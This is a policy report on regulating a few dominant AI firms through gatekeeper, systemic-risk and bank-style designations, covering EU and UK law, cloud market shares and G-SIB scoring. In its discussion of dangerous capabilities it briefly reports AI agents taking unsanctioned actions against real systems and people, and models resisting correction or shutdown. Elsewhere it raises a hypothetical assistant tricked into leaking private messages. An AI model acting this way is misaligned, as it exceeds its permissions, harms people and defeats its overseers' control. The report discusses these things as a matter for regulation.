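# Supervising a few dominant AI firms through gatekeeper and systemic-importance designations

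## What designation is and why AI firms are candidates for it

Designation is a formal decision that a firm, service or model belongs to a class with extra duties and closer supervision. Three existing regimes use it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act applies it to large digital platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers, which it calls gatekeepers. Banking law applies it to banks whose failure would damage the wider financial system. The EU's AI Act has an upper tier for the most capable general-purpose AI models. A handful of companies now supply most of the chips, data centres and leading models behind AI, and several proposals would extend one of these regimes to them or create a similar one.

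### Rules for everyone and duties for a few

Most business law applies to companies of every size, so a ban on false advertising binds both a corner shop and Amazon. A designation regime can bar a gatekeeper from conduct that is lawful for its smaller rivals, such as listing its own apps first in an app store. The main argument for this unequal treatment is that tests, reports and audits are expensive, and requiring them of every firm would burden hundreds of companies that could do little damage. But someone then has to set a threshold, and companies near it have a reason to stay just below it.

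Designation also changes when the law acts. A competition authority that suspects abuse normally investigates and has to prove its case after the conduct has happened, which is called ex post enforcement. Duties on a designated firm apply in advance, or ex ante, whether or not anyone can yet show harm. Acting early will sometimes forbid harmless conduct, but a fine imposed late may come after a rival has already closed, and some harms have no remedy at all. Outside the countries that build the leading models, AI law mostly acts after the fact. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the legal texts of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and finds that prohibitions target uses of AI systems nearly four times more often than their capabilities.

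Regulation in the narrow sense sets a standard, such as the amount of capital a bank must hold. Supervision is continuing oversight of a named firm by an authority that can examine it, demand information and order changes. A bank supervisor, for example, reads loan files, talks to managers, and can make them change the bank's practices before it has broken any rule. One authority often both regulates and supervises.

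AI oversight tends to lack the power to give orders. Schwab and colleagues found that governments had set up almost every evaluation body in the sample without power to act on its findings. Outside the EU, none of the jurisdictions imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. Such a body can test a model and publish a worrying result, but the developer still decides what happens next.

### The five parts of a designation regime

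Any designation regime has to specify what it designates, what triggers designation, how a firm can contest it, which extra duties follow, and how a firm can leave the regime.

A designation can apply to a service, a model or a whole firm, and this choice determines how much of a company is supervised. If it applies to a model, a developer can run one model under strict duties and another under none. If it applies to the firm, the duties can also cover unreleased projects and internal use of AI. Rules that apply to the developing firm are called entity-based regulation.

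Designation depends on a numerical threshold, a regulator's judgement or, more often, a mix of the two. A threshold is quick to apply, and firms can check their own position against it. Using judgement, a regulator can also designate firms that the threshold misses, but this takes longer and probably leads to litigation.

For AI, the usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A rule of thumb for a language model of standard design is to multiply six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes in training. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. California's Senate Bill 53, as Schwab and colleagues summarize it, sets the threshold for a "frontier model"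 at 10²⁶ operations.

Training compute is appealing as a trigger largely because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it is only a rough measure of a model's capability, since a better training method gets more capability from the same number of operations. A fixed threshold can also become outdated quickly. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run, at roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that growth continued, the largest run would pass ten times that figure in about seventeen months.

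A firm that meets the numerical threshold may still have a reasonable argument that it should not be designated. Much then depends on who has to prove what, and on whether the duties apply during the dispute. If they do not, a rich company can delay them for years by going to court.

The duties that come with a designation reflect the concern that led lawmakers to create it. A gatekeeper has to treat the businesses that depend on it fairly, a very large bank has to hold more capital, and the provider of a systemic-risk model has to test it and report serious incidents. Borrowing one of these regimes for AI means adopting its duties too, and they may fit badly.

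How a designation ends gets less attention than it should. An authority can reassess firms every year and drop those that no longer qualify, or leave each designation in place until the firm applies for release. Without an effective way to remove firms, supervisors spend scarce time on companies that no longer matter much. In AI, that could happen within a couple of years.

### The AI stack in late 2026

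The AI stack consists of the layers behind an AI product, which are chips, cloud computing, models and applications. How concentrated each layer looks depends a good deal on what one counts.

Nvidia leads in AI chips. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of AI computing power at about three-fifths. The Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *摩根大通分析师：英伟达AI算力合约份额从83%降至39%* (2026) reports figures from Michael Cembalest, a strategist at JPMorgan's asset management arm. By his figures, Nvidia took 83% of AI chip revenue from 2023 to 2025, but its processors make up only 39% of the computing infrastructure that labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic have already arranged to buy. A regulator would see something near a monopoly in the past sales but a large supplier with serious rivals in the future contracts.

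Google seems to be a main beneficiary, through its in-house chips (TPUs). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google's TPU Moment*, reports that OpenAI plans to buy them, that Oracle will rent them out, and that Anthropic has tied roughly $400 billion of its computing commitments to them.

All such figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database covering Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, relies on estimates because chip companies do not consistently disclose exact sales. Most of its ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. A supervisor with the power to demand sales figures would not have to rely on estimates.

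Three companies hold most of the market for cloud computing, the renting out of data-centre capacity. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports Synergy Research Group's estimates for the third quarter of 2026, which give Amazon Web Services (AWS) 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% of a market worth $168 billion that quarter. No other company has more than 4%. A year earlier the same three had 29%, 20% and 13%. Their combined share fell from 62% to 61% while the market grew by 55%, and most of the change in market share was among the three. SpaceX, which bought xAI, and Anthropic entered the top ten for the first time, with 3% and 2%.

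Ownership of AI chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, and that Google alone held roughly a quarter. Epoch AI converts every chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used older chip, by comparing specified peak speeds, so real performance will differ somewhat.

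In 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary decision to treat Amazon and Microsoft as gatekeepers for their cloud services. The Open Markets Institute, in *Levelling The Playing Field for Cloud Services*, welcomed the decision but objected that it leaves out Google's cloud, and called for changes to the Act's duties so that they fully cover unfair practices in the cloud. The institute campaigns for tougher action against dominant firms, so its support is expected. But Synergy's worldwide figures give some support to its complaint, because of the three companies, Google is the one that gained three points of market share in a year.

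In its data on compute use, Epoch AI tracks five model developers as the leaders: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX's AI division. China is the other country where companies build the most capable models. Anthropic's revenue has grown fast. In its filing for a stock market listing, the company reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). It then took in $17 billion in revenue in a single quarter, while its losses grew (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). By November its run rate, which scales recent sales up to a full year, was $81 billion (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). Anthropic also warned in the filing that growth may slow sharply.

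Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the big cloud companies for computing power. By Rijo's reading of the filing, Anthropic owes Amazon, Google and Microsoft at least $269 billion for it, which is more than three years of revenue at the November rate. (Parekh, who gives a figure of $400 billion, sorts commitments by type of chip, while Rijo sorts them by supplier, so the two figures should not be added together.) The same three companies also resell Anthropic's models, and Google competes with it directly.

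Applications are the products people use, from chat assistants and coding tools to the AI features in office software. These products vary so much that a single market share figure means little for this layer. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell their own assistants, alongside the many companies that build products on their models. Google is a major presence at all four layers.

### Three concerns that pick out different firms

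Market power is the oldest reason for designating a firm. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than several. (Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, takes money from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon.) Training a model is expensive, but each answer it then produces costs little, so the average cost falls as sales grow. If F is the training cost, q the quantity sold and c the cost of serving one more unit, the average cost is F/q + c. In an invented example where training costs $1 billion and serving a batch of a thousand answers costs $1, a firm that sells a billion batches spends an average of $2 on each. A rival with the same training and serving costs but a tenth of the sales spends $11. Scarce data, talent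 and computing power make entry harder still. Vipra and Korinek worry most about a model producer extending its market power into applications, where competition would otherwise keep prices down.

In 2023 OpenAI was the clear leader and Anthropic a much smaller challenger. Three years later, no single company is alone at the frontier. The paper allowed for "a single, or a small number of, producers", and so far the market has a small number. Economists call a market contestable if newcomers can still enter it, and it is harder to say whether one could do so here without the backing of a cloud giant.

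A dominant AI firm can also cause harm by failing. When thousands of hospitals, banks and offices rely on one model or one cloud, an outage, a security flaw or a bankruptcy affects them all at once. Vipra and Korinek list this among the harms of concentration, but losing a supplier can be just as harmful when it charges low prices and acts fairly.

Dangerous capability concerns what a model can do, regardless of who sells it or whether it has any customers yet. Schwab and colleagues name help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and behaviour that resists correction or shutdown. They also cite tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people in nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs.

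These criteria therefore produce different lists of firms. Nvidia is an obvious candidate on grounds of market power, but a rule about model capabilities would not cover its chip sales. The French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere fall below California's 10²⁶ threshold on estimated compute, according to Schwab and colleagues, but if a government ran its offices on a Mistral model, a failure would still matter a great deal. A new laboratory with one enormous training run and no sales would exceed the threshold even though no customers depended on it. A list of the largest chip owners would also be a poor guide to dangerous models, because most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google would probably be one of the few companies on every list.

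A remedy for one concern can also worsen another. More rivals would weaken a dominant firm, but Vipra and Korinek point out that competitive pressure may push developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. Openly available models reduce concentration but also give malicious users more tools. Lawmakers who have not decided which concern comes first will have trouble choosing what should trigger designation or what duties should follow from it.

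### Few firms and one supervisor

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public. It can happen without bribery, because officials who deal with the same company every week depend on it for information, get used to its view of what is feasible, and may hope to work there one day. Vipra and Korinek list growing capture among the likely results of concentration in AI. Designation makes capture a greater concern because a single authority supervises a few rich firms. Each firm has a great deal to gain from a friendly supervisor, and there may be no second authority reviewing the same files.

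The three existing regimes differ in what they designate, how, and who does the supervising:

| Regime | Object | Trigger | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | A firm, for particular digital services it runs | Size thresholds, or the Commission's own assessment | European Commission |
| Banking rules for systemically important institutions | A bank or banking group | A yearly score, plus supervisors' judgement | Bank supervisors, such as the US Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank |
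| EU AI Act, systemic-risk tier | A general-purpose AI model | High-impact capabilities, presumed above a training-compute threshold, or a Commission decision | AI Office, within the European Commission |

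## The case for gatekeeper rules, as in the EU Digital Markets Act

A hotel that gets most of its bookings through one website cannot easily leave it, even on bad terms. Supporters of gatekeeper rules start from this kind of dependence. A company that controls businesses' access to their customers can charge for that access. It can also shut out businesses that compete with its own products by ranking them lower or withholding technical features from them. The European Parliament's *Digital Markets Act*, an official summary of the law, calls such a company a "private rule-maker".

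A firm's power in one market can also carry over into another. *Will the EU Designate AI Under the Digital Markets Act?* (Kirkwood, 2025) gives the example of Google, which has roughly 90% of the world's search market and now puts its own AI answers into its search results. A new AI company would have to win those users one at a time.

Ordinary competition law can deal with all of this, but slowly. An authority has to define the market, show that the company dominates it, and prove that it abused that dominance. In 2010 the European Commission opened a case against Google for favouring its own price-comparison service. It reached a decision in 2017 and won the final appeal in 2024. The AI market would probably change greatly during a case that long, since ChatGPT is only four years old.

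The case for gatekeeper rules is strongest where businesses have no other way to reach their customers, as with app developers and phone operating systems. It applies less clearly to chatbots, because a dissatisfied user can easily open another one. Ayşe Gizem Yaşar of the London School of Economics and coauthors, whose work Kirkwood summarizes, argue that switching gets harder as AI tools merge with a person's search, email and other services, because data and projects are difficult to move.

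### Who counts as a gatekeeper

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) applies only to companies that provide a core platform service, one of ten listed kinds of digital service. These are online intermediaries such as marketplaces and app stores, search engines, social networks, video-sharing services, messaging services, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising. Selling chips is not on the list, so the Commission could not designate Nvidia as a gatekeeper for its AI processors, however dominant they became.

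A company that provides a listed service is a gatekeeper if it passes three tests. Each test calls for judgement, so the Act attaches numbers to it and presumes that a company which reaches them passes:

| Test | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one, and the same service in at least three member states |
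| A service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably soon | Both user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

A business user uses the service to supply goods or services to end users, and everyone else on the service is an end user. In an app store, the developer is the business user and the phone's owner is the end user. For unlisted companies, the Act uses an equivalent fair market value. An AI developer with modest European sales could therefore meet the financial threshold because of how highly its investors value it.

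A company that meets all the numerical thresholds has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it. The company can argue that it is an exception, but the Commission may reject the arguments without further inquiry if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions. If the arguments do, the Commission can open an investigation and should aim to finish within five months. The company has the burden of proof throughout.

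Companies sometimes win this argument. The European Commission decided not to designate Microsoft's Edge browser, and the EU's General Court has since upheld that decision, according to the Commission's news page on the Act. The Commission also decided against designating Apple's advertising and maps services. When the Commission did designate, the court mostly supported it. The court dismissed Apple's challenges over the App Store and iOS and confirmed the designation of Meta's Messenger, but struck down that of Facebook Marketplace. By then the Commission had released Marketplace, in April 2025, because the service no longer had enough business users. Going to court does not suspend the duties unless a judge orders it, so a rich company cannot count on litigation to delay them.

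The Commission can also designate a company that falls short of the numerical thresholds. To do so, it opens a market investigation and considers factors such as the company's size, network effects, access to data, and how hard it is for users to switch. It should aim to give the company a preliminary view within six months and to finish within twelve, though neither deadline is binding.

The Act also covers companies that are not yet entrenched but foreseeably will be. The Commission can apply some of the duties to them, limited to those needed to stop them from entrenching themselves by unfair means. This seems well suited to a fast-growing AI developer, provided it offers a listed service.

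The Commission must review every gatekeeper at least once every three years and look for new ones every year. So far it has designated Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple, Booking.com, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft.

### What a gatekeeper has to do

Designation covers particular services of a company. Amazon has been a gatekeeper for its marketplace since 2023, but that designation places no obligations on its cloud business. Once the Commission lists a service, the company has six months to comply and to report how it did so. It must also show that its measures work.

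The Digital Markets Act forbids self-preferencing, which means a gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies. Gatekeepers must also let businesses tell their customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, which matters most in app stores that charge a commission.

Several duties concern data. A gatekeeper may not use private data from the businesses on its platform to compete against them, as a marketplace might do by studying which of its sellers' products do well and copying them. It needs a user's consent before it combines personal data from different services. It must give businesses free access to the data their own activity generates. A gatekeeper that runs a search engine must also share data on rankings, queries and clicks with rival search engines on fair terms, after anonymizing any personal data.

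The interoperability duties require the company behind an operating system or virtual assistant to give outside products free access to the same features its own products use. Messaging services also have to connect with rivals that ask for it, starting with text messages between two people, then adding group chats within two years of designation and voice and video calls within four.

Other duties make it easier to leave. Users must be able to uninstall apps, change default settings, and take their data with them. A gatekeeper may not require people to sign up for one core platform service to use another, or impose disproportionate terms on those who want to end a contract.

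When it is unclear what a duty requires, the Commission can open a specification proceeding, even if no one has broken the rules, and settle the details in a binding decision within six months. For breaches, it can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales, or 20% for repeat breaches (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). A company that receives three non-compliance decisions within eight years counts as a systematic offender. If it has also kept or strengthened its position, the Commission can order changes to the structure of its business or temporarily bar it from certain acquisitions.

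### How AI comes under the Act

Generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code, is not a core platform service. A Commission policy brief from September 2024, which Kirkwood quotes, describes two ways the Act can still apply. An AI company may offer one of the listed services and meet the tests. Or a gatekeeper may build AI into a service the Commission has already designated, in which case the duties also cover the AI features. The duties for Google Search therefore cover Google's AI answers.

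The virtual assistant category looks promising, but its definition is narrower than the name suggests. A virtual assistant has to process requests and, based on them, give access to other services or control connected devices. A chatbot that only writes text would probably not qualify. One that books flights or orders groceries through other companies' services has a much better claim, and AI developers now sell many such products.

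Google's Android has been the main test of these rules for AI. On 27 January 2026 the Commission opened specification proceedings on how Google should open Android to competing AI services and share search data with rival search engines. It published draft measures, consulted other companies, and then made two sets of measures binding. The first gives competing AI services equal access to Android features that Google's Gemini can use. An assistant that cannot respond to a spoken command or read the screen, for example, is a worse product even if its model is better. The second gives rival search engines access to data that, in the Commission's view, only Google can collect at scale.

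The Commission had six months to make these decisions, while its decision in the price-comparison case took almost seven years. This is decent evidence that rules set in advance work faster, although Google was already a gatekeeper for both services. It does not yet show that competing assistants will gain users.

The Commission also had to review the whole Act by May 2026. It consulted businesses for the review, using a separate questionnaire on AI to ask what prevents them from developing competing models and products. The review, published in April, found that the Act "remains fit for purpose", according to the Commission's summary.

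It also credited the Act with opening up opportunities for businesses and giving users more control over their devices. The Commission enforces the Act itself, so its favourable verdict is not surprising. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that generative AI was still missing from the list of services in September.

Representatives of France, Germany and the Netherlands have supported adding AI services to the Act's list of core platform services. Yaşar and coauthors give two reasons to do so. The Act does not cover a company like OpenAI if it offers nothing on the list, and the ban on making users sign up for a second service applies only when both are core platform services. Alba Ribera Martínez, a competition law scholar, disagrees, arguing that most of the duties do not suit a standalone AI service and that the limits on combining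 personal data would come too late, since a developer has already combined the data by the time its model is good enough to attract a designation. Gatekeepers might also withhold AI features from Europe.

Ribera Martínez is probably right that the existing duties fit badly. But her alternative, enforcing the Act against AI features inside designated services, does little about a developer that sells other businesses access to its model. Those businesses depend on the developer much as app makers depend on an app store, and the developer may compete with them. The nearest category on the Act's list, cloud computing, is not a close match.

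Adding a new category of service to the Act would take years. The Commission would have to investigate, report within 18 months, and propose an amendment for the European Parliament and the member states to pass. But the Commission can extend existing duties from one listed service to another on its own, which is one reason reformers have focused on cloud computing, which is already listed.

### Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds

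The Act has covered cloud computing from the beginning, but its user thresholds suit cloud services poorly. A shop that runs its website on Amazon Web Services (AWS) is Amazon's customer, but the people who buy from the shop may not know Amazon is involved. AWS and Microsoft's Azure do not meet the numerical thresholds, so the Commission had to rely on a market investigation.

The Commission opened separate investigations into AWS and Azure on 18 November 2025, with help from the Dutch competition authority. Both services had failed the month before. According to *歐盟擬將 AWS、Azure 列為守門人 數位市場法案劍指高額雲端資料傳輸費* (葉, 2026), the AWS outage affected at least 113 services, the Azure outage disrupted Heathrow Airport, and the two failures directly caused the investigations. If so, the Commission used a law about fair markets to respond to a concern about reliability. The Act does not require cloud services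 to stay online, though easier switching might help customers avoid depending on one supplier.

On 25 June 2026 the European Commission told Amazon and Microsoft that it intended to designate them as gatekeepers for their cloud services. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) gives the reasons. Both companies are already gatekeepers for other services, which the Commission takes as proof of their impact on the EU market. AWS and Azure are the largest and second-largest clouds in the EU and have led the market for years. They seem to have outpaced their competitors in capacity and investment, and their customers find it costly to leave.

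The Commission also found that Amazon's and Microsoft's AI tools and partnerships have become "a decisive factor in cloud procurement", and that AWS and Azure appear to keep much of the new demand that AI creates. A business may choose a cloud for the models it offers and then find that its data and software are hard to move. The Commission uses the AI tools as evidence that the cloud is a gateway, and the designation would not make them a core platform service in their own right. One weakness in this reasoning is that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all resell Anthropic's models, so a customer who wants those models can choose from at least three clouds.

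Amazon objects that a cloud does not stand between business users and end users in the way the Act requires. This is a serious argument about the second test, and the low user numbers give it some support. But lawmakers put cloud computing on the list, and they would hardly have done so if no cloud could pass. Foo reports in *EU targets Amazon, Microsoft cloud units for Big Tech "gatekeeper" rules* that Amazon also complains of overlapping rules, since the EU's Data Act already regulates the cloud. Amazon has a point about fees at least, because the Data Act bans charges for switching provider from 12 January 2027.

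Microsoft replied that ignoring "the growing power of Google Cloud and Gemini" would distort the market. Market shares for 2026 support the claim about growth, but they are a better reason to investigate Google than to leave Azure alone. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, warned that designating every successful cloud provider could stifle innovation. A lobby group for European providers, which together have about 15% of the EU market, welcomed the investigation.

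According to a Bloomberg report that Stan cites, the Commission had drafted a decision by early October and planned to adopt it in November. It did not adopt one that month, and on 6 December *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not announced the designations, though two unnamed sources expected them. If it announces them before the end of the year, the duties will apply from about the middle of 2027, some nineteen months after the investigations began, which is quick for a competition case but slow given how fast AI changes.

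It is also uncertain how much the duties would achieve. The rule on ending contracts fits the cloud well. So does the rule against using business customers' private data, since Amazon and Microsoft sell AI products that compete with those of companies renting their servers. But the ban on self-preferencing concerns ranking, and the Act's definition of ranking mentions search engines, marketplaces, social networks, video platforms and virtual assistants but not the cloud.

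The Commission seems aware of the problem, because it opened a third investigation in November 2025 into whether the duties work for cloud services. It held expert discussions on interoperability, prices and contract terms in July 2026, and its report is due by May 2027. Amazon and Microsoft could therefore become gatekeepers before the Commission has decided what their duties should be.

Kirkwood cites researchers at the AI Now Institute who would go further and bar cloud providers from the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other AI products run. A ban would remove the conflict of interest instead of policing it, but it would need new legislation or a finding of systematic non-compliance.

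### ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, a separate law from the Digital Markets Act. The Digital Services Act deals with illegal content and with the risks that very large online services pose to society, such as harm to elections, public health or children. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function. ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in this tier, according to *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under stricter rules* (Schumacher, 2026).

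OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of its service, pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish a register of the advertisements it shows. But the designation is based on search, and a large share of what people do with ChatGPT involves no web search. The duties may not apply when someone asks it to draft a letter or talks to it about a personal problem.

Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They see an argument for including chat anyway, because the law requires search engine providers to also assess risks from "related systems". The Commission will have to settle the matter through its supervision.

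Reports disagree about when the duties begin. Politis' *EU Places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under Stricter DSA Rules* (2026) says OpenAI has four months from notification but puts the deadline at the end of November, only three months after the designation. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) gives the end of December, and Vermeulen and Lemoine give January 2027. Four months from 31 August is the end of December, so the later dates are almost certainly right.

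Vermeulen and Lemoine think ChatGPT could now become a gatekeeper service under the Digital Markets Act too, since search engines are on the Act's list of covered services. OpenAI has far more search users than the threshold of 45 million, and its valuation is many times the €75 billion threshold. A bigger obstacle for such a new service is that it must exceed the user thresholds for three consecutive years, though the Commission could open a market investigation instead. A designation would weaken one of the arguments for adding generative AI to the list, because OpenAI would no longer escape the Act, although developers without a search product still would.

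### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gives the regulator more discretion. The Competition and Markets Authority can give a company strategic market status in a digital activity if it finds that the company has substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance. The company must also have a turnover above £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. The Act has no fixed list of services, so the authority could designate a company for generative AI without a new law.

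The British competition authority also writes requirements for each company, whereas EU gatekeepers all have the same duties. The British rules should therefore fit better, but they do not take effect on designation alone, because the authority must first consult the public on each requirement. In October 2025 it designated Google for general search. The designation covers the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant.

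### Fair markets and safe models

Gatekeeper duties govern how a company treats its customers and competitors. They do not require a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities, protect it from theft or report accidents. Google could comply fully with the Android measures and still release a model that helps people build weapons.

Opening up a platform can create new risks. If rival assistants get the same access to Android as Gemini, more software of varying quality will be able to act on a person's phone. The Act lets a gatekeeper protect the integrity of its system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. The Commission can also grant exemptions for public health or public security.

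Suppose Google blocked a competitor's assistant because strangers could trick it into revealing private messages. Google would have a commercial motive as well as a safety reason, and the Commission would be right to ask for evidence. Its officials would then have to judge how safe the assistant is, and the Act contains no standard for that.

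## How banking law singles out systemically important institutions

Banking law singles out certain firms because of the damage their failure would cause, whereas gatekeeper rules are meant for companies that are doing well.

A bank funds itself mostly with borrowed money. Of every €100 in loans and securities it owns, perhaps €95 comes from depositors and other lenders and €5 from its shareholders. The €5 is its capital. If the bank loses €6, its capital is gone and it cannot repay everyone. Some of its lenders are other banks, which then take losses too. A bank in trouble also has to sell securities quickly, which lowers their price for everyone else who owns them. Depositors at healthy banks may withdraw their money in case their bank fails too.

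Governments often step in to prevent this. In 2008 the US authorities rescued the investment bank Bear Stearns, the insurer AIG and the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, but not Lehman Brothers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Too Big to Fail” Financial Institutions* (2024). In 2023 they guaranteed the uninsured deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which were far smaller than the largest American banks.

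Lenders who expect a rescue have less reason to discourage a bank from taking risks. Suppose the bank with €5 of capital can make a bet with even odds of gaining or losing €10. The bet as a whole breaks even, but the shareholders gain €10 if it succeeds and lose only their €5 if it fails, so it is worth €2.50 to them on average. The other €5 of the loss falls on the lenders, who would normally charge more interest or refuse to lend. If they think the government will repay them, they keep lending cheaply and taxpayers carry the risk, a problem economists call moral hazard.

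With €10 of capital, the shareholders would bear the whole loss, and the bet would no longer be worth anything to them. This is why the main extra duty on very large banks is to hold more capital.

### How the score works

Central banks and supervisors agree on international banking standards in the Basel Committee, but the standards bind banks only once countries adopt them. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* contains the formula for identifying such banks, or G-SIBs. The formula measures how much damage a bank's failure would do to the world economy, not how likely the bank is to fail.

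That makes sense for a rule about capital. If one bank's failure would do twice as much damage as another's, the first bank has to be half as likely to fail for the expected damage to be the same. So a very large bank needs a larger capital cushion even if its managers are careful.

The formula has thirteen indicators in five categories, and each category counts for a fifth of the score. For each indicator, the Committee divides the bank's amount by the total for a sample of large banks, then multiplies by 10,000 to get basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The sample contains the 75 largest banks in the world, the previous year's G-SIBs and any others that national supervisors add. The sample's total exposures were about €112 trillion at the end of 2024, so a bank with exposures of €2.25 trillion had a share of about 2%, or 200 points for size.

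Here is the calculation for an invented bank, with one average share for each category:

| Category | What the indicators measure | Share of sample | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 2% | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Claims on and debts to other financial firms, and securities outstanding | 3% | 300 |
| Substitutability | Payments, safekeeping of clients' assets, underwriting and trading volume | 2.5% | 250 |
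| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, hard-to-value assets, and securities held for trading or sale | 4% | 400 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and liabilities outside the home country | 1.5% | 150 |

The overall score is the simple average, (200 + 300 + 250 + 400 + 150) / 5 = 260.

A bank with at least 130 points is a G-SIB. From there the scale rises in buckets of 100 points, each with its own capital surcharge, which the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* lists. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, publishes the names every November. Yicai Global's *FSB Keeps China’s Five Large State-Owned Banks in Same Buckets* (2026) and 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) report the latest list, of 25 November 2026:

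| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | None |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Seven, including Barclays, Goldman Sachs and UBS |
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Sixteen, including Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo |

With 260 points, the invented bank is in bucket 2. It needs extra common equity (shareholders' money and retained profits) equal to 1.5% of its risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. If that total is €500 billion, the bank needs €7.5 billion in extra equity. If it cut its share in the complexity category from 4% to 2.4%, its score would fall to 228, which would move it to bucket 1 and reduce the extra equity it needs by €2.5 billion.

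The Committee wants banks to do this kind of arithmetic, so it publishes the sample totals and thresholds. But many of the indicators are balances on a single date, usually 31 December, so a bank can trim its positions in December and rebuild them in January.

The top bucket is deliberately left empty to deter banks from growing into it. Moving up a bucket normally raises a bank's capital requirement by half a percentage point, but moving from bucket 4 to bucket 5 raises it by a full point, or €5 billion for a bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets. If a bank reached bucket 5, the Committee would add buckets with higher surcharges above it, so that further growth could still raise the bank's requirement. The empty bucket is weak evidence of how well the deterrent works, since only JPMorgan Chase is in bucket 4.

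Because the score is a share of a total, it measures a bank's size relative to other banks and doesn't reflect growth in the whole system. The sample's total exposures rose from €66 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112 trillion at the end of 2024. A bank that grew by the same 69% would have kept the same size score, although its failure would probably do more damage.

Supervisors can override the formula, for example by adding a bank that scores below 130. The Basel Committee expects such cases to be rare and wants documented evidence for them. A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower the bank's requirement than to raise it, while the reverse is true for foreign supervisors. The Committee explains this by saying that it sets minimum standards, but the rule is also a sensible guard against governments that want to be lenient with their own banks.

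Although the scoring formula is mechanical, it depends on the Committee's judgment about what results are sensible. In 2013 the Committee found that the substitutability category affected banks that dominate payments, underwriting or safekeeping more than it had intended, so it capped that category at 500 points. The cap was still in place when the current text took effect in 2021.

The same 29 banks have been on the last three lists of global systemically important banks. In 2026 only BNP Paribas moved up, to a 2% surcharge, and only the Japanese bank MUFG moved down, to 1% (Walker, *BNP Paribas faces G-Sib capital hike as MUFG wins relief*, 2026). Under the timetable in the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), an increase takes effect in January, fourteen months after the list comes out, while a reduction normally applies at once. BNP Paribas will therefore have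 until January 2028 to meet a requirement based on its business at the end of 2025. A two-year delay seems tolerable for a bank but would be long for an AI developer.

### What else a systemic bank has to do

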